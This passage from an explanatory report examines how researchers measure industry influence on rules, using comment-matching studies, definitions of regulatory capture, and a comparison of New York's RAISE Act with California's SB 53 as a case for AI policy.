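Registers that require officials to report meetings can record lobbyists who never register. The White House log is one example, and it also gives some measure of officials' attention. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* found that the average meeting had four OMB participants under President Obama and three in President Trump's first term, when there were more meetings.

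Researchers who use a register assume that officials log every meeting and that companies do not switch to channels it doesn't cover. Yackee discusses a proposal to make agencies record contacts that take place before a proposed rule in the docket, and warns that it could discourage companies from giving officials information they need. Private contacts would also appear to increase when a new register opened, so counts from before and after would not be comparable.

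Even when a contact is docketed, the record may not show what the company wanted. Yackee therefore thinks surveys may remain the best way to study private lobbying, and suggests questioning officials as well as lobbyists so that researchers can check one group's answers against the other's.

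## From recorded opposition to influence on AI rules

Even a complete and correctly coded record of companies' requests would not show whether those requests had any effect. To find out, political scientists usually compare the requests with the final rule.

### Counting matches

The usual method has three steps. Coders read each comment on a proposed rule and record whether its author wanted more regulation, less, or the rule as drafted. Coders also compare the proposed rule with the final one and record which way the agency moved. Finally, the researcher counts how often the agency moved in the direction a group wanted, or uses a statistical model to test whether it moved further when more of the group's members wrote in. The coders who compare the rules should not have read the comments, because someone who knows that a company asked for a longer deadline is likely to notice that the deadline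 got longer.

In the invented reporting rule, the agency proposes that developers report serious incidents within three days, Alder asks for fifteen, and the final rule gives them ten. This is a match if coded for direction, but a failure if coded for whether Alder got what it asked for. Measured as distance, Alder got seven of the twelve extra days it wanted, or 58%.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001, largely from workplace and transport safety agencies. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that this influence grew with businesses' share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a business advantage.

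This study's subject makes it more relevant to AI safety than most research on rulemaking, but its sample is smaller than the 1,700 comments suggest. All the comments on a rule share one outcome, so the study has only 30-odd cases of an agency changing or keeping its proposal. The rules also drew fairly few comments, averaging fewer than 60 each.

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. Members of Congress follow AI closely, so industry comments might count for less on AI rules than on obscure ones. But legislators can also help industry. *Policy Influence* (Judge-Lord) found that coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved, and that those members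 sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

### Money and outcomes on 98 issues

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, interviewed lobbyists about 98 issues in Washington and followed what happened to each one. They found that the resources on each side explained little about which side won.

Both results can be true. Yackee and Yackee studied rules that an agency had already decided to write, so some change was likely and the question was which way it would go. Most of the 98 issues involved attempts to change existing policy, and most of those attempts failed, so the defenders of existing policy usually won whether or not they had more money. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so wealth may have influenced policy before the study began.

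There are few binding federal AI rules to defend or repeal, so evidence of industry influence comes mostly from proposed bills. Most bills in Congress die even when nobody opposes them, so if an association opposes five safety bills and all five die, that alone does not show that it influenced the outcome. To estimate its influence, a researcher needs to compare those bills with similar ones that the association ignored.

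Business's success may also depend on the type of opponent it faces. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) used a random sample of 98 issues from 1998 to 2002 to examine how business's success rate varied with its opponent. This design would suit AI well, because a developer may face a safety group on one bill and a rival developer on the next.

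### Half the requirements changed anyway

A count of matches means little without a baseline for how often agencies change things nobody asked them to change. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, provide one for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They split proposed rules into single requirements, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match comments to the requirements they addressed. They then checked whether each requirement stayed unchanged in the final rule. Their results cover 12,243 proposed requirements from 29 rulemakings.

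The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Even if comments caused the whole 17.5-point gap, they would account for only about a quarter of the revisions to the requirements with five or more commenters. A study that looked only at those requirements could easily attribute the revisions to the comments.

The gap in revision rates between contested and uncontested requirements may not come from comments at all. Some rulemakings may attract more comments and also change more. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the contested ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is compatible with no effect and with a large one.

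The EPA revised about 6,330 requirements, but matched comments addressed only 684, so at least 89% of the revised requirements had no matched comment. The share that had no comment at all is probably lower, because only about a third of the comments in the selected rulemakings had text that the researchers could analyse. Many of the others existed only as attachments, where organisations often put their detailed requests. Fan and Yao recovered a sample of 1,634 attachments, but the count misses any requests in the rest.

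They also found that the EPA revised requirements with at least one opposing comment about as often as those with at least one supporting comment (62.3% and 68.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). This is weaker evidence against influence than it seems, because some requirements fall into both groups and "revised" covers changes in either direction. A monitoring duty that industry opposed counts as revised whether the agency made it stricter or cut it in half. A study of industry influence would also need to code whether each change made the requirement stricter or looser.

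Coders can make judgements of this kind reliably. Fan and Yao each coded 150 pairs of proposed and final requirements without seeing the program's labels. They separated changes of wording from changes of substance by asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently, and their kappa on that distinction was 0.82. The program, which measured how similar the two texts were, scored only 0.14 against the agreed human codes, because a small change in wording can be a large change in substance. In the invented rule, for example, replacing "three days" with "thirty days" alters only one word but changes most of the burden. Haeder and Yackee also used software to compare texts, so the larger changes they linked to lobbying were not necessarily the more important ones.

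### Citations without changes

When an agency publishes a final rule, it explains how it dealt with the comments, and researchers can use these explanations as evidence that it listened. Love (2026) tested this in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, which tracks changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

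Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. Levin (2025) describes how the Supreme Court came to treat responding to comments as a procedural duty, whereas courts had previously considered it as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. A careful agency therefore answers its critics in writing, and presumably takes the most care with those who can afford to sue.

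Counting every citation as a success would overstate the commenters' success about threefold. Even among the third that do count as successes, some may be changes the agency would have made anyway. But an agency can also adopt a suggestion without citing it, so citations can miss influence.

Measured influence also depends on the kind of request. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. The rate was above half for requests that only sought clearer language, and significantly lower for substantive requests. A company can therefore raise its measured success rate by adding minor requests. If it makes two substantive requests and loses both, its rate is zero. If it also asks for six clarifications and gets four, its rate is 50%, but the rule is hardly any easier to comply with.

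### Other explanations for a match

A match shows only that the group got the result it wanted, which *Policy Influence* calls lobbying success. Treating success as influence can lead to several kinds of error, some of which overstate the group's influence while others understate it.

The agency might have made the change anyway. Fan and Yao mention White House review, statutory deadlines, the threat of litigation and second thoughts among the agency's own technical staff as other possible causes. If the agency's engineers had already objected to three days, Alder's comment matches the change but did not cause it. Another error is to credit the comment for a change Alder secured in an unrecorded meeting. Alder did have influence in that case, but not through the comment.

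Companies can also ask for more than they want. If Alder would have been content with ten days, it got everything it needed, yet its distance score is 58% because it asked for fifteen. If it had asked for thirty, the same final rule would have scored 26%. Differences in scores between companies therefore partly reflect how boldly each one bargains.

Agencies may weaken a proposal before publishing it. Suppose officials wanted reports within one day but proposed three because they expected developers to object. If the final rule also sets a three-day deadline, comparing the proposed and final rules will show no influence, even though expected opposition tripled the deadline. The political scientist Rachel Potter, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies strategically use their power over the rulemaking process to insulate themselves. If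 they do this by softening proposals in advance, the strongest opponents could appear to have the least influence.

Groups also choose when to campaign or comment. *Policy Influence* finds little evidence that mass letter-writing campaigns directly improve a coalition's chances, but notes that groups may decide whether to run a campaign based on how likely they think they are to win. If they run campaigns only when they expect to lose, the campaigns will look useless even when they help. Companies' comments will look influential even when they have no effect if companies comment mainly on points the agency is ready to concede.

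Researchers can ask officials what changed their minds. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. These answers are useful, but officials have an obvious reason to remember the evidence that persuaded them more readily than the pressure they faced.

### From influence to capture

Proving that industry captured a regulator is harder still. Research has often found that agency decisions correlate with what particular interests want, but Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, stresses that it remains difficult to show that capture occurred and how far it went. In Tran and colleagues' summary of Carpenter's argument, a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

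Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, an AI developer that persuades an agency to fix an unworkable deadline has influenced the rule, but the result isn't capture. Nor is it capture when an agency writes a bad rule on its own initiative, even if industry welcomes it. Coders can establish that a rule matches a request. To call the result capture, they must also show that the request caused the change and that the change harmed the public, and whether it did harm depends on what the public interest requires.

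People disagree about what counts as capture, which makes a neutral measure hard to build. An article in the online magazine ProMarket cites the lack of metrics for identifying capture and the lack of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias as obstacles. A panel of AI safety campaigners and a panel of start-up investors could agree on every change made to a bill and still disagree about whether it was captured.

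### Why federal AI dockets can't yet answer the question

The method needs both a proposed rule and a final rule, and federal AI policy has produced few such pairs. The 40 dockets that Tran and colleagues studied include both proposed rules and requests for information, and many had not led to regulation, so the researchers could not test influence against outcomes.

Requests for information are a poor fit for the method. An agency that wants to turn one into a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal and take comments again, and until then a coder has no draft text to compare with a later version. The 10,068 responses to the White House's request about its AI Action Plan have this problem. A researcher could check which companies' ideas appear in the plan, but a match might only mean that the company and the administration already agreed.

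State legislatures offer better material, since they publish successive versions of a bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on the most powerful AI models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders, and the legislature passed those amendments in 2026. The table compares the original and amended versions with California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025.

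| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train such models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
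| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

The law became much weaker between the two versions. The maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90%, and the release ban disappeared. The ban was the only one of these provisions that could have kept a model off the market. If a trade association had asked in writing for a narrower scope, lower penalties, no release ban and a longer deadline, it would have got three of its four requests, a success rate of 75%.

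That score would not show how much the association had influenced the law. Because New York's lobbying reports omit positions, a researcher would have to assemble the real list of requests from letters and public statements, and would miss any that companies made privately to the governor's office. Hochul may also have wanted the two largest technology states to have similar rules, whatever industry preferred. Three of the four provisions ended up the same as California's or close to them, and she presented the amended act as building on California's framework.

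California's provisions may reflect industry pressure, since legislators there lowered the penalty and raised the revenue threshold in response to opponents. If New York then copied those provisions, companies that lobbied in California may have benefited in New York without writing a letter there. A study that treated each state's bill as a separate case would miss this, and might credit New York's opponents with changes that California's opponents had won.

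The 72-hour deadline is the most informative row. Companies had sought longer deadlines on similar bills, as Anthropic did on SB 1047, but New York did not adopt California's 15-day deadline when it adopted the rest. Neither copying nor industry pressure therefore explains the whole outcome. Dated drafts of the amendments would help separate the two explanations. For example, if they showed that the governor's office proposed the $1 million penalty before any company asked for it, the case for industry influence on that provision would be much weaker.

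### When a company asks for rules

Support for a rule is as hard to interpret as opposition. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules for the leading AI developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

The accusation relies on what Wei and colleagues call the classic model of capture, in which established companies support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep new competitors out. Their own definition also covers companies that lobby for weaker rules. "Capture" can therefore mean that industry made a law too strict or too lax, and Anthropic has faced criticism from both sides. Hashim had objected that the company's draft federal bill was too weak. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly when companies make them in their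 own interest, so a coder shouldn't treat an accusation as evidence of capture.

Amodei's position is easy to code as support, but that code does not distinguish between possible motives. A company may fear the risks it describes, want to burden its rivals, hope that a moderate federal law will displace stricter state ones, or already do most of what the rule would require, and more than one of these may be true.

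To tell companies' motives apart, researchers can look for cases where those motives predict different behaviour. A company that wants to keep competitors out should resist exempting smaller firms, while one worried mainly about the most powerful models has less reason to. Anthropic still spoke in support of California's SB 53 after legislators raised its revenue threshold, which left fewer companies classed as large developers. This is some evidence that Anthropic's support was not meant to keep competitors out, although a company with that motive might still have backed the bill after losing the argument over the threshold.
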